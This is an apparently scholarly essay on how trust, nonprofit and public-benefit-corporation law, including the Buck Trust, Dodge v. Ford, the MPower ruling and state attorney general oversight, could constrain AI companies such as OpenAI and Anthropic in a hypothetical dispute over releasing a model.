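Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975. Her will left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for "other non-profit charitable, religious or educational purposes in that county". *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) traces how the restriction to Marin became a problem. Buck's oil shares were valued at about $11.7 million in the tax proceedings, but Shell bought them in 1979 for more than $253 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, also served four neighboring counties, and according to its account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, Marin was soon getting far more than the other four combined.

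The foundation could vary a donor's terms without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to spend money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then petitioned for cy pres. It argued that the fortune was far larger than expected, that the neighboring counties needed the money more, and that keeping it all in Marin was therefore "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not contend that Marin's charitable needs had been met, and a consultant it had hired thought no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs.

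Early in the trial, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. That evidence could show that money would do more good in Oakland, but not that spending it in Marin was impracticable. The foundation still had to show that its grants in Marin were inefficient, so its staff testified about the shortcomings of charities they had previously praised. Those charities turned against the foundation. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and asked to resign as trustee.

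A group of objectors kept the case going, and in August 1986 Thompson ruled against them. He wrote that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". He also rejected the idea that Buck would have changed her mind about a larger fortune. The law professor John Simon had argued that foundations usually spread large sums more widely than small ones, so she might have wanted to share her unexpected wealth. Thompson found that she had meant the money for Marin whatever its value. (Dale suggests that a donor worried about this point could add "I really mean it!")

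Nobody appealed, so the decision is one trial judge's view and not a strong precedent. Later changes to the law were modest. Under the current Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, a court may act when a fund far exceeds what its purpose needs, but not merely because there is a "better use" for the money. Some courts have been more flexible. In 2007 Iowa's highest court let a city move a memorial garden and fountain because the original site stood in the way of a large development. The judges thought the city should plan the development to maximize its potential.

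### Does a mission mean "do the most good"?

The Buck decision suggests that trustees do not have to find the best possible use for a charitable trust's money. Buck's trustees could spend the money only in Marin County, and the prospect of doing more good elsewhere did not remove that limit. Within the county, they could have funded a theater instead of a clinic without abusing their discretion, even if the clinic would have helped more people.

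This affects two arguments about an AI company's mission. The first is that the company should leave AI altogether because buying mosquito nets would save more lives per dollar. A trustee bound by OpenAI's clause could not accept that argument, because the clause concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is management's argument in the running case that releasing the model would do more good than waiting. A trustee could accept that argument, because it falls within the clause, but could also reject it in favor of caution. If the clause said that AGI must be safe, management's argument would be weaker, because a larger benefit would not excuse ignoring an express condition.

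The Buck Trust is also a rare case in which a judge applied a phrase almost as broad as OpenAI's. The settlement reserved 20% to 25% of the money for one to three major projects based in Marin but serving "all humankind". The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* reported that Thompson had 21 proposals to choose from, including an institute for world peace and a center for studying estuaries. He chose a center on aging, an institute on alcohol and drug problems, and an educational institute. Brylawski's *Buck Trust to Finance Aging Center* reported that the center on aging received a $65 million endowment.

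Thompson could do this because the parties had agreed to let him choose from a list of concrete projects. Another judge might reasonably have picked the peace institute. A court can apply words like these if someone gives it the job, but it will be choosing among defensible options, much as a board would.

### The visitor, a private judge of the founder's rules

The founder of an English college or hospital could choose in advance who would interpret its statutes. The founder could name a visitor, often a bishop, to inspect the institution and settle disputes about its rules. Members who disagreed about what a statute required could petition the visitor, whose answer bound them.

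*Philips v Bury* (1694) established that a visitor's decision was final. The Bishop of Exeter, as visitor of Exeter College, Oxford, had removed its head, Arthur Bury. Bury refused to accept his removal, and most of the King's Bench judges sided with him. Chief Justice Holt dissented, arguing that founders who give their own property may set the rules for its use and choose who judges disputes about them, so the ordinary courts should not rehear the visitor's decision. The House of Lords adopted his view.

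In the United States, boards took over most of this role. New Hampshire tried in 1816 to remake Dartmouth College by enlarging its board and placing overseers above it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract the state could not impair. Justice Story added that when a charter has trustees govern a college, the trustees also hold the visitor's power, although courts can still act if the trustees abuse their trust. This protected Dartmouth from politicians, but it also let the people running the college interpret its rules, with no separate private judge above them.

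English visitors kept their power longer. The University of Hull made Edgar Page, a philosophy lecturer, redundant. He argued that its statutes allowed dismissal only for good cause, but the visitor disagreed. In *Page*, reported in 1993, the House of Lords held by three to two that courts could not correct a visitor's mistake about a university's internal law. Courts could step in only if the visitor had acted outside the office's jurisdiction, abused its power or denied someone a fair hearing.

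By then Parliament was already moving disputes away from university visitors. Legislation in 1988 began to remove employment disputes, and a 2004 act took away student complaints, most of which now go to an independent adjudicator. Visitors were often dignitaries with little time for such cases, and it had become harder to defend letting a private judge decide disputes over someone's job or degree when no court could correct the judge's legal mistakes.

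OpenAI and Anthropic have no visitor. If they did, the researchers in the running case could ask the visitor whether mass unemployment was a "safety and security" issue and get a binding answer. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on would have had a similar role, but only in deciding whether AGI had arrived. A visitor for an AI company would have to be independent of its management and able to understand its models. If the visitor misinterpreted the mission, there might be no appeal.

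### Delaware purpose trusts and who can enforce them

Delaware has changed the rule from *Morice* by statute. The statute, as published by CounselStack, allows a noncharitable trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", even if the trust has no beneficiaries. The trust's founding document can name someone to enforce the trust in place of a beneficiary, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint an enforcer if none is available.

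Unless the document provides otherwise, people with more than a general public interest in the purpose can also ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. An ordinary member of the public who cares about the purpose has no such right. The document can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust, so whoever drafts it largely decides who can complain. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders enforce it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as outside counsel.

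The statute addresses the lack of an enforcer more clearly than it addresses vagueness. It does not require a purpose to be precise, but an enforcer who accused the trustees of ignoring "the long-term benefit of humanity" would still have to persuade a judge that their decision fell outside those words. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) also extends cy pres to these trusts, although a trust's terms can override the court's power.

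Business owners use purpose trusts to give control of a company to people who do not gain directly when profits rise (Oregon State Bar, *Stewardship Trusts*, 2025).

### What carries over to corporations

Trust law reaches nonprofit corporations, such as the OpenAI Foundation, more directly than it reaches PBCs.

| Rule | Nonprofit corporation | PBC | Delaware purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose too vague to apply can void the gift or trust | Not if the purpose is charitable | No | Unclear |
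| Courts review decisions for abuse of discretion | By analogy | By analogy | Directly |
| A court can redirect assets by cy pres | Directly for restricted gifts, and often for other charitable assets | No | Directly, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise |
| Who usually enforces the purpose | Attorney general | Stockholders | Enforcer |

For a nonprofit corporation, much depends on whether a gift came with restrictions. In California, a gift to a charitable corporation can be for charitable purposes even if the donor never mentions a trust, as the court explained in *Estate of Faulkner*. But Brody (2004) cites a federal case in which publicity for the March of Dimes, a fundraising campaign, did not limit how the charity could use the donations. A donor who gave to OpenAI because of what its website promised could draw on the first principle, and OpenAI could answer with the second.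 (Elon Musk's lawsuit included a claim that his donations had created a charitable trust.)

Courts also treat directors somewhat differently from trustees. The UK Supreme Court called a charitable company "analogous" to a trustee because the company must use its assets only for charitable purposes. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's highest court judged a charity's directors largely by the standards of corporate law, even though they had a special duty to advance the charity's goals.

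A PBC is further removed from trust law. Its assets are not charitable property, and it can change its mission clause by amending its certificate, without petitioning for cy pres. Charity law can still affect OpenAI Group indirectly, because the Foundation's directors must use their power over the company for the Foundation's purpose. Suppose OpenAI Group released the model after the Safety and Security Committee had ordered it to wait, and the Foundation refused to consider replacing the company's directors. A complaint about the release would rest mainly on corporate law and the restructuring agreements, while a complaint about the Foundation's refusal could draw on charity law.

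## How much discretion directors have

Justice Story's view of Dartmouth left the people who ran the college to interpret its rules. A similar argument gives a company's directors the last word on its mission:

1. The law puts the board in charge of managing the company, and applying the mission is part of managing it.

2. Courts defer to the board's decisions.

3. Hardly anyone else can sue.

So, in practice, the mission requires whatever the board decides it requires.

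Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board of a PBC "shall manage or direct the business and affairs" of the company, and ordinary corporations have nearly the same rule. But a certificate or an agreement can take particular decisions away from the board, as the restructuring agreements did by letting the SSC halt a release. The power to manage also doesn't include the power to settle what the certificate means. A court asked to interpret the wording would do so for itself, and a new board could abandon the old board's interpretation at its first meeting. Even clear authority can fail in practice. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Altman was back at OpenAI four days after its board fired him in 2023.

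Few people can sue. For example, only stockholders with a large enough holding can enforce a PBC's duty to balance. Many bad decisions will therefore go uncorrected, but that doesn't make them right, and one determined plaintiff may be enough to get a decision corrected. The two best-known cases about the purpose of an ordinary corporation, on Ford and craigslist, both began with complaints from minority stockholders.

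### The business judgment rule and what defeats it

Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Courts presume that a decision meets these conditions, so a stockholder who sues has to bring facts that suggest otherwise. Without such facts, the directors win even if their decision lost a lot of money. Courts defer because judges know less about business than directors do, and because directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would avoid sensible risks.

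Four things can defeat the rule:

- **Conflict of interest.** In the running case, a director who owned the data centers that would host the new model would have a conflict. Wanting the company to stay in business is not a conflict, although it may sway directors just as much. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing that Lévesque cites, so a director there could honestly feel that the company needs a new model's revenue.

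- **Bad faith.** A director acts in bad faith by voting to release the model while believing that the mission forbids it. Spite can also count.

- **Lack of information.** In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no study of what it was worth. Directors who refused to look at the researchers' evidence would run a similar risk. They don't have to look at everything, though, because the test is gross negligence.

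- **Acting outside the stated purpose.** If a certificate limited a company to medical software, its directors could not take it into weapons. With a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity, this limit will seldom matter.

Directors who approved a transaction usually have to prove to the court that it was fair if most of them had a conflict of interest. Otherwise, the business judgment rule protects cautious and bold boards equally, as does the courts' restraint toward trustees.

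### Ordinary corporations: Ford and craigslist

By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had far more cash than it needed. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and planned to spend the money on a huge new plant while cutting the price of cars. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of the industrial system to as many people as possible. John and Horace Dodge sued. They owned a tenth of the company and were building a rival carmaker.

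In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the company from building a new plant, which Henry Ford had defended partly on humanitarian grounds. The court reasoned that judges "are not business experts" and that the company's plans had worked well so far.

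The craigslist case concerned a website that carries most classified ads for free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who owned the rest, later adopted a poison pill, a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more stock. They feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs and give up craigslist's public-service mission to make more money.

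Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down in 2010. He wrote in his opinion, available on the Delaware Courts website, that the two men had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

Chandler did not object to the free advertisements. He explained that under the business judgment rule, a court accepts any rational judgment that helping other people will eventually help stockholders. But courts review takeover defenses more strictly, because even well-meaning directors may want to keep their seats. They ask whether the directors acted within a range of reasonableness. Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture led to higher profits, and Chandler found that they had adopted the plan partly to punish eBay for competing with them.

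Alphabet's directors could therefore hold back a profitable Google DeepMind model on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and invite regulation. They would face greater legal risk if they admitted they were choosing caution even though it would cost stockholders money. Directors of ordinary companies thus have a reason to describe public-spirited decisions as good long-term business, so outsiders can learn little about their motives from what they say.

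### Nonprofits: a board that redefined its purpose in order to sell

Nonprofit directors have the usual duties of care and loyalty, which Modern Healthcare (2006) describes as governing *how* a board decides. Many courts and lawyers add a duty to follow the organization's stated mission, called the duty of obedience, which comes from charitable trust law. A board that decides what the mission means could get around this duty by changing its interpretation whenever the old one became inconvenient. Fried (1999) refused to let a board do that in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*.

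The hospital was a leading center for specialist care and teaching. Its certificate gave its purpose as running a hospital and a school for postgraduate medical training. In January 1999, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center, offered to buy its buildings. The board hired an adviser who would earn 1% of the value of any deal, and within weeks it voted to sell. Under the final plan, the hospital would close, a developer would build apartments on part of the site, and much of the roughly $41 million in proceeds would be available for walk-in diagnostic and treatment centers in poorer parts of New York.

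The hospital network Continuum and another hospital, Lenox Hill, each offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum would have covered all the hospital's losses for five years and invested up to $15 million. The board rejected both offers after its adviser misdescribed them.

The board claimed that its purpose had not changed because the certificate used the word "hospital", which New York's health law defined to include diagnostic and treatment centers. Fried, the trial judge, called this argument "sophistry". He relied on how people had understood the mission for generations and on the board's own conduct. The board had authorized an amendment to the certificate to cover the new centers, and it would hardly have needed to do so if the old wording already covered them.

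Fried concluded that the board had adopted the new purpose because of the sale, when it should have examined the purpose carefully first. He wrote that turning away from a charity's central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". Sloan Kettering's plan to expand its breast cancer center was "extremely worthwhile", but that did not justify the sale, because the board had to advance its own hospital's purposes.

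The case is of limited help in challenging an AI nonprofit's decisions. New York law required the hospital to convince a court that selling nearly all its assets would promote its purposes, so the board had the burden of proof. An AI nonprofit would not normally need a court's approval to release a model. The hospital also had a specific mission, whereas OpenAI's directors could say that almost any plan still serves humanity.

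Fried's method would still be useful. Suppose management asked to release a lucrative model, and that same week the Foundation's directors decided that "safety and security" does not cover mass unemployment. A judge could ask whether the directors had held that view before, who had advised them, and whether those advisers stood to gain. The answers might show that the directors chose the interpretation to allow the release, even if the wording could support it.

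### PBCs: sections 362, 365 and 366

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. The category can be small, as with MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. Anthropic's chosen benefit is about as general as a specific benefit can be, because it covers all of humanity over the long term.

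Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stated benefit with stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. It sets no weights or order of importance.

Section 365(b) limits challenges to a poor balance. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a translator who lost work to a new model could not accuse them of breaching one. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to stockholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision fails this last test only if no sensible person would support it. In the running case, sensible people support both release and delay, so either decision would pass it. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the provision as a business judgment rule in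 statutory form.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. If the director had no conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a director who carelessly neglected the mission would usually owe no damages. A company that wanted its directors to take balancing more seriously could state in its certificate that a failure to balance does count as bad faith or disloyalty.

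Section 366 requires a report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must state the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company has met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

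Anthropic publishes its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which sets out five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. In the running case, the researchers could quote the safety aim and management the aim of sharing benefits. Publishing the aims can still embarrass a board that later drops one.

### Why balancing is weaker than priority

Suppose the higher estimate of risk in the running case is correct. If we count only living people, release would bring 100 units of benefit and an expected loss of 150, so it would set the mission back by 50. Suppose release would also bring stockholders 80 units of profit, not included in the 100.

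A director who had to put the mission first would hold the model back. A director who balances could give profit equal weight, score release at +30 (100 − 150 + 80), and vote for it. Another could give profit half weight, score release at −10 (100 − 150 + 40), and vote to wait. The total favors release whenever profit's weight is above 0.625 (50 ÷ 80), and section 365 does not specify whether a weight that high is allowed. Balancing therefore lets directors sacrifice the mission for profit as well as profit for the mission.

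A certificate can replace balancing with priority on chosen subjects, as OpenAI Group's does by making the mission the only consideration on safety and security. Such a term changes what the directors of different companies need in order to defend a decision:

| Directors of | Role of profit | To hold the model back | To release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The goal | A plausible link between caution and long-term value | An informed, honest business decision |
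| Anthropic | One interest among three | An informed, disinterested balance | An informed, disinterested balance |
| OpenAI Group, on a safety issue | Not a reason in itself | An honest view that the mission favors waiting | An honest view that the mission favors release |

Even under a mission-only rule, money can matter, because management could argue that profit is a means to the mission if revenue from one model would pay for safety research on the next. That argument may sometimes be right. Directors who accept it should at least ask whether the money will go to safety research and whether the company could raise it another way.

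A mission-only rule may also conflict with Delaware law. Section 365(a) requires every PBC's board to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, and a certificate cannot contradict state law. A stockholder who lost money on a delayed model could argue that the rule is therefore invalid. OpenAI could answer that stockholders knew the terms when they bought their shares, and that Delaware's attorney general wanted this rule. No court seems to have decided the question.

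### The first ruling on selling a PBC

When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, generally requires its directors to seek the best price for stockholders. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. According to Gadinis, Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Gadinis said a PBC's charter is meant to avoid that situation.

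Delaware first authorized public benefit corporations in 2013. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), almost no case law addressed what their directors owe stockholders in such a sale until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a dispute about MPower Financing.

According to Cooley (2026), MPower needed cash quickly to meet the terms of its debts. Two lenders, who already owned about 25% of its stock, offered $20 million on terms that could raise their share to about 85%. They could convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Directors appointed by a lender stepped aside, and a committee of three independent directors looked for alternatives before approving the deal. Other stockholders sued, saying the committee had not looked hard enough.

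Cook dismissed the case. He held that a duty to get the best price is incompatible with a duty to balance three interests, so *Revlon* does not bind PBC directors. He then applied section 365(b). The stockholders accepted that the committee was disinterested, and they criticized its search only on financial grounds. To show that the committee was uninformed, they had to allege that it had failed to inform itself about all three interests, but they had said nothing about students or MPower's public benefit. Cook left open whether a court should examine more closely how a PBC's board balances those interests in a sale of control.

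The ruling gives PBC directors a good deal of discretion, but it came from a dispute in which investors complained that they had received too little, so it does not establish what happens to a board that neglects its mission for profit. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because nobody had alleged that they failed to balance competing interests, not because their records proved that they had balanced them.

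Cooley therefore advises boards to record how they weighed each interest and expects sophisticated minority stockholders to demand those records before suing. In the running case, the researchers would have good reason to send the board their objections in writing, since directors who ignored a written warning would find it harder to claim they were informed.

Minutes can leave out a great deal, though. Twenty doctors told the Manhattan hospital's board about their concerns, but the official minutes filled one page and didn't describe those concerns. The director who prepared the minutes told the court that a corporate lawyer keeps minutes "sanitized". A court order then forced the disclosure of 26 pages of staff notes.

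### How xAI left

Directors may be able to get rid of the balancing duty if they find it inconvenient. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

In May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Few people noticed, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion says that Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings that month, and that xAI had never published the impact reports people expect from such a company.

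Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity. xAI may have dropped it for a more ordinary reason, such as preparing for its merger with Musk's social network X the following year. Either way, the status did little to constrain xAI and was easy to drop.

Delaware has also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Until 2020, converting into or out of a PBC required a supermajority vote of stockholders, and those who objected could demand that the company buy them out at a fair price. Delaware removed both rules, as Cooley explains. Approval by the board and an ordinary majority of the votes can now be enough, unless the company has added its own protections. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission. At Anthropic, a company that the founders organized holds 50.1% of the votes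 on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic, so outside investors could not win such a vote without it. Those investors might want to drop PBC status, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it could lead some investors to value the stock less highly.

### Directors who sit on two boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Value the Markets' *OpenAI reverses course* quotes the nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, as saying the company "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". When they act as Foundation directors, the same people must serve the nonprofit's mission and have no duty to increase returns for the company's investors.

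Delaware law does not let such directors reduce one duty to accommodate the other. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study showing that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share. UOP's other directors approved a price of $21 without seeing the study. Delaware's highest court held that the two men owed full loyalty to both companies.

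OpenAI's two boards share a mission clause, whereas Signal wanted a low price and UOP's other stockholders wanted a high one. On a safety issue, someone who sits on both OpenAI boards should normally have the same duty on each. On other issues, the two duties can differ. Suppose the researchers are worried about mass unemployment, and this does not count as a safety issue. Using the earlier figures, the director could lawfully vote for release at OpenAI Group because 80 units of profit outweigh a loss of 50 to the mission. At the Foundation's next meeting, the same director would have to consider whether the company's board was failing the mission and whether to replace its members, including that director.

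A director who serves both the company and the Foundation faces a more ordinary conflict over money. The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires, so a decision that is generous to the Foundation comes at the expense of the company's stockholders. They could argue that the director is not "disinterested" and has lost the protection of section 365(b). An attorney general could instead complain that the director asked for too little for the Foundation.

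Directors with a conflict usually step aside and let others decide, as some of MPower's did. This would be difficult at the Foundation, where Kolter is the only director without a seat on the company's board. OpenAI could appoint more directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. They would be freer to judge the company, but without their own staff they would rely on its management, or on the directors who sit on both boards, to tell them what it was doing.

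## Attorneys general as supervisors of charitable purposes

Most of OpenAI Group's directors also direct the charity that is meant to oversee it. If they neglect the mission, someone outside both boards has to object, and under American law that is usually a state attorney general.

### Why the state speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

If a trustee cheats the three grandchildren a trust was set up to support, any of them can sue. In a charity for the poor, or for all of humanity, each beneficiary stands to gain too little to pay for a lawsuit. If the law let all of them sue, the charity could spend its funds answering people who dislike its choices. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for enforcing charitable purposes, and American states gave their own attorneys general the same role.

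The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's has authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because it does business and holds assets there. A California statute gives its attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their founding documents and protecting their assets. No charity controls Anthropic, so neither attorney general has a similar role there.

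An attorney general can investigate a charity and subpoena documents and testimony. If the charity plans a large transaction, such as selling its main business, the attorney general can object, and investors are reluctant to fund a deal that a court might undo. An attorney general can also sue, asking a judge to make directors follow the charity's purpose, repay money or give up their seats. The attorney general can also settle with the charity, dropping an objection or a lawsuit in exchange for promises.

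### Contesting the board's reading or replacing it

None of these powers lets an attorney general decide what a mission clause requires. In court, the attorney general is one of the parties, and a judge who thinks the directors chose honestly between reasonable options will rule for the directors. An attorney general can publish an interpretation, as Delaware's Kathy Jennings did when she called OpenAI's purpose a "public safety mission" in a Delaware Department of Justice press release. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" can be read that way but doesn't mention public safety, and OpenAI's directors would not break any rule by preferring another reading.

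An attorney general can obtain a commitment through a settlement without a judge having to agree that the organization's mission requires it. For example, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, a rule that is not in OpenAI's mission clause. OpenAI adopted the rule because the two attorneys general wanted it and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring.

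A bargain like this comes close to giving an attorney general authority to interpret the charity's mission, but an attorney general can make one only when the charity needs something from the office. OpenAI doesn't need either office's consent to release a model.

### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross kept the rest and remained a nonprofit, so it argued that it had not converted into a business and did not have to hand over its assets to charity. The state's Department of Corporations, which was the lead agency because it regulated health plans, at first accepted this argument.

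Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the department changed its position. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion on terms that put more than $3 billion into two new health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

OpenAI had a similar structure before 2025, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that took investors' money. The Blue Cross settlement is a good precedent for making a charity's leaders account for the full value of what they convert. It is a weaker precedent for interpreting a mission, because officials mostly argued about how much the public was owed and did not try to decide which patients a charitable insurer should cover or at what price.

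The public received money and gave up control of the insurer. That may be a fair exchange when the purpose is health, since a foundation can pay for clinics. It suits OpenAI's mission less well, because a foundation with $3 billion, or even $100 billion, can't use the money to reverse someone else's decision to release a dangerous model.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave most of his fortune to a trust that runs a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust had more than half its assets in Hershey Foods stock and controlled about three-quarters of the company's votes. Its trustees looked for a buyer so that the school would depend less on one company.

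Residents protested because they feared that a new owner would close local plants. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, was running for governor that year. He asked the county court that oversees trusts to block a sale, arguing that it would harm the community. The trustees said that Fisher's office had earlier encouraged them to diversify.

The judge granted a temporary injunction in September. The trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley and abandoned the sale. An appeals court upheld the injunction the same week. Fisher had only needed to delay the deal until the trustees gave up, and no court ever made a final ruling on whether selling would have breached the trust.

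The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008, from movements in the share price, that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. That is a large loss for a charity that exists to educate children. A defender of Fisher could reply that Hershey built the town, the factory and the school as one project, so the school's purpose cannot be separated from the town's welfare. But Fisher's interpretation was also the one that local voters wanted, though he lost the election. Pennsylvania soon changed its law to require a charity's trustees to consider a company's economic importance to the surrounding community when making investment decisions.

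### The OpenAI review

Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan to restructure. In December OpenAI set out its first plan, under which a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Much like the Blue Cross outcome, this would have left the nonprofit with an endowment instead of control. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The plan would also have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general, because the charity they supervise would no longer have controlled it.

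On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI mentioned its discussions with the two offices and advice from civic leaders. It was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign by former employees and legal scholars, so it is hard to tell how much the attorneys general achieved by themselves. The new plan also removed the caps on investors' profits, which had reserved any returns above a set level for the nonprofit.

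Negotiations went on for almost six more months. Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, and focused on keeping the mission ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting the nonprofit fair financial treatment and fair access to OpenAI's technology. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations".

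The restructuring agreements of late October 2025 left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. They also gave it a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, judged the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. It also worries that the warrant, by rewarding rapid growth, gives the charity a reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public. In the running case, the Foundation's directors could find that the charity's finances favored release.

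### What the California memorandum lets the attorney general supervise

Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the Foundation, the mission and "the public beneficiaries". They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. The directors already had most of these duties, but breaching them would now also breach a signed agreement with California. A San Francisco judge who heard the case would apply Delaware's standards, including its deference to honest directors.

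The other supervisory terms mainly help the attorney general find out what is happening:

| Term | What it provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | OpenAI Group reports at least annually on progress toward its mission | No required contents beyond that |
| Meetings | The Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee is available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often if needed | Nothing requires publication |
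| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission, a cut in its special voting rights, or a headquarters move out of California | Model releases are not on the list |
| Paid experts | The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense | Only to review material transactions on the notice list |
| Court | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes | The memorandum sets no penalties |

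OpenAI's notice starts the 21-day period only if it includes all the material facts. The rule on experts is less generous to the attorney general, who could bill the Foundation for a banker to study a merger but not for a computer scientist to study a model. Because the Foundation pays, the charity's money covers the cost of checking on the company.

In the final paragraph, California Attorney General Bonta also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none" and states that his office relied on what OpenAI had told it. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts about the restructuring. If OpenAI turned out to have concealed any, the office could argue that its promise no longer held.

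In the running case, none of the notice requirements would alert Bonta to the dispute. If a researcher told his office about it, he could call an extra meeting and ask what the Safety and Security Committee had looked at. He would have a fair case against the Foundation's directors if the committee had ignored the researchers' evidence, or if someone had overruled it to protect revenue. If the committee had studied the evidence and honestly sided with management, he would probably lose.

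The attorney general could also argue that mass unemployment is a "safety and security" issue. His office negotiated that phrase, but this may not help him much, because the memorandum excludes any understandings, "oral or otherwise", that are not in its text. Like OpenAI, he would have to persuade the judge using only the memorandum's wording.

### The first year

The most detailed account of compliance comes from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met, including keeping the mission unchanged and publishing the Charter. It presumed OpenAI was complying with another eight, such as holding the regular meetings and training directors who sit on both boards. It rated three as potentially breached: putting the mission first on safety, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors.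 The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

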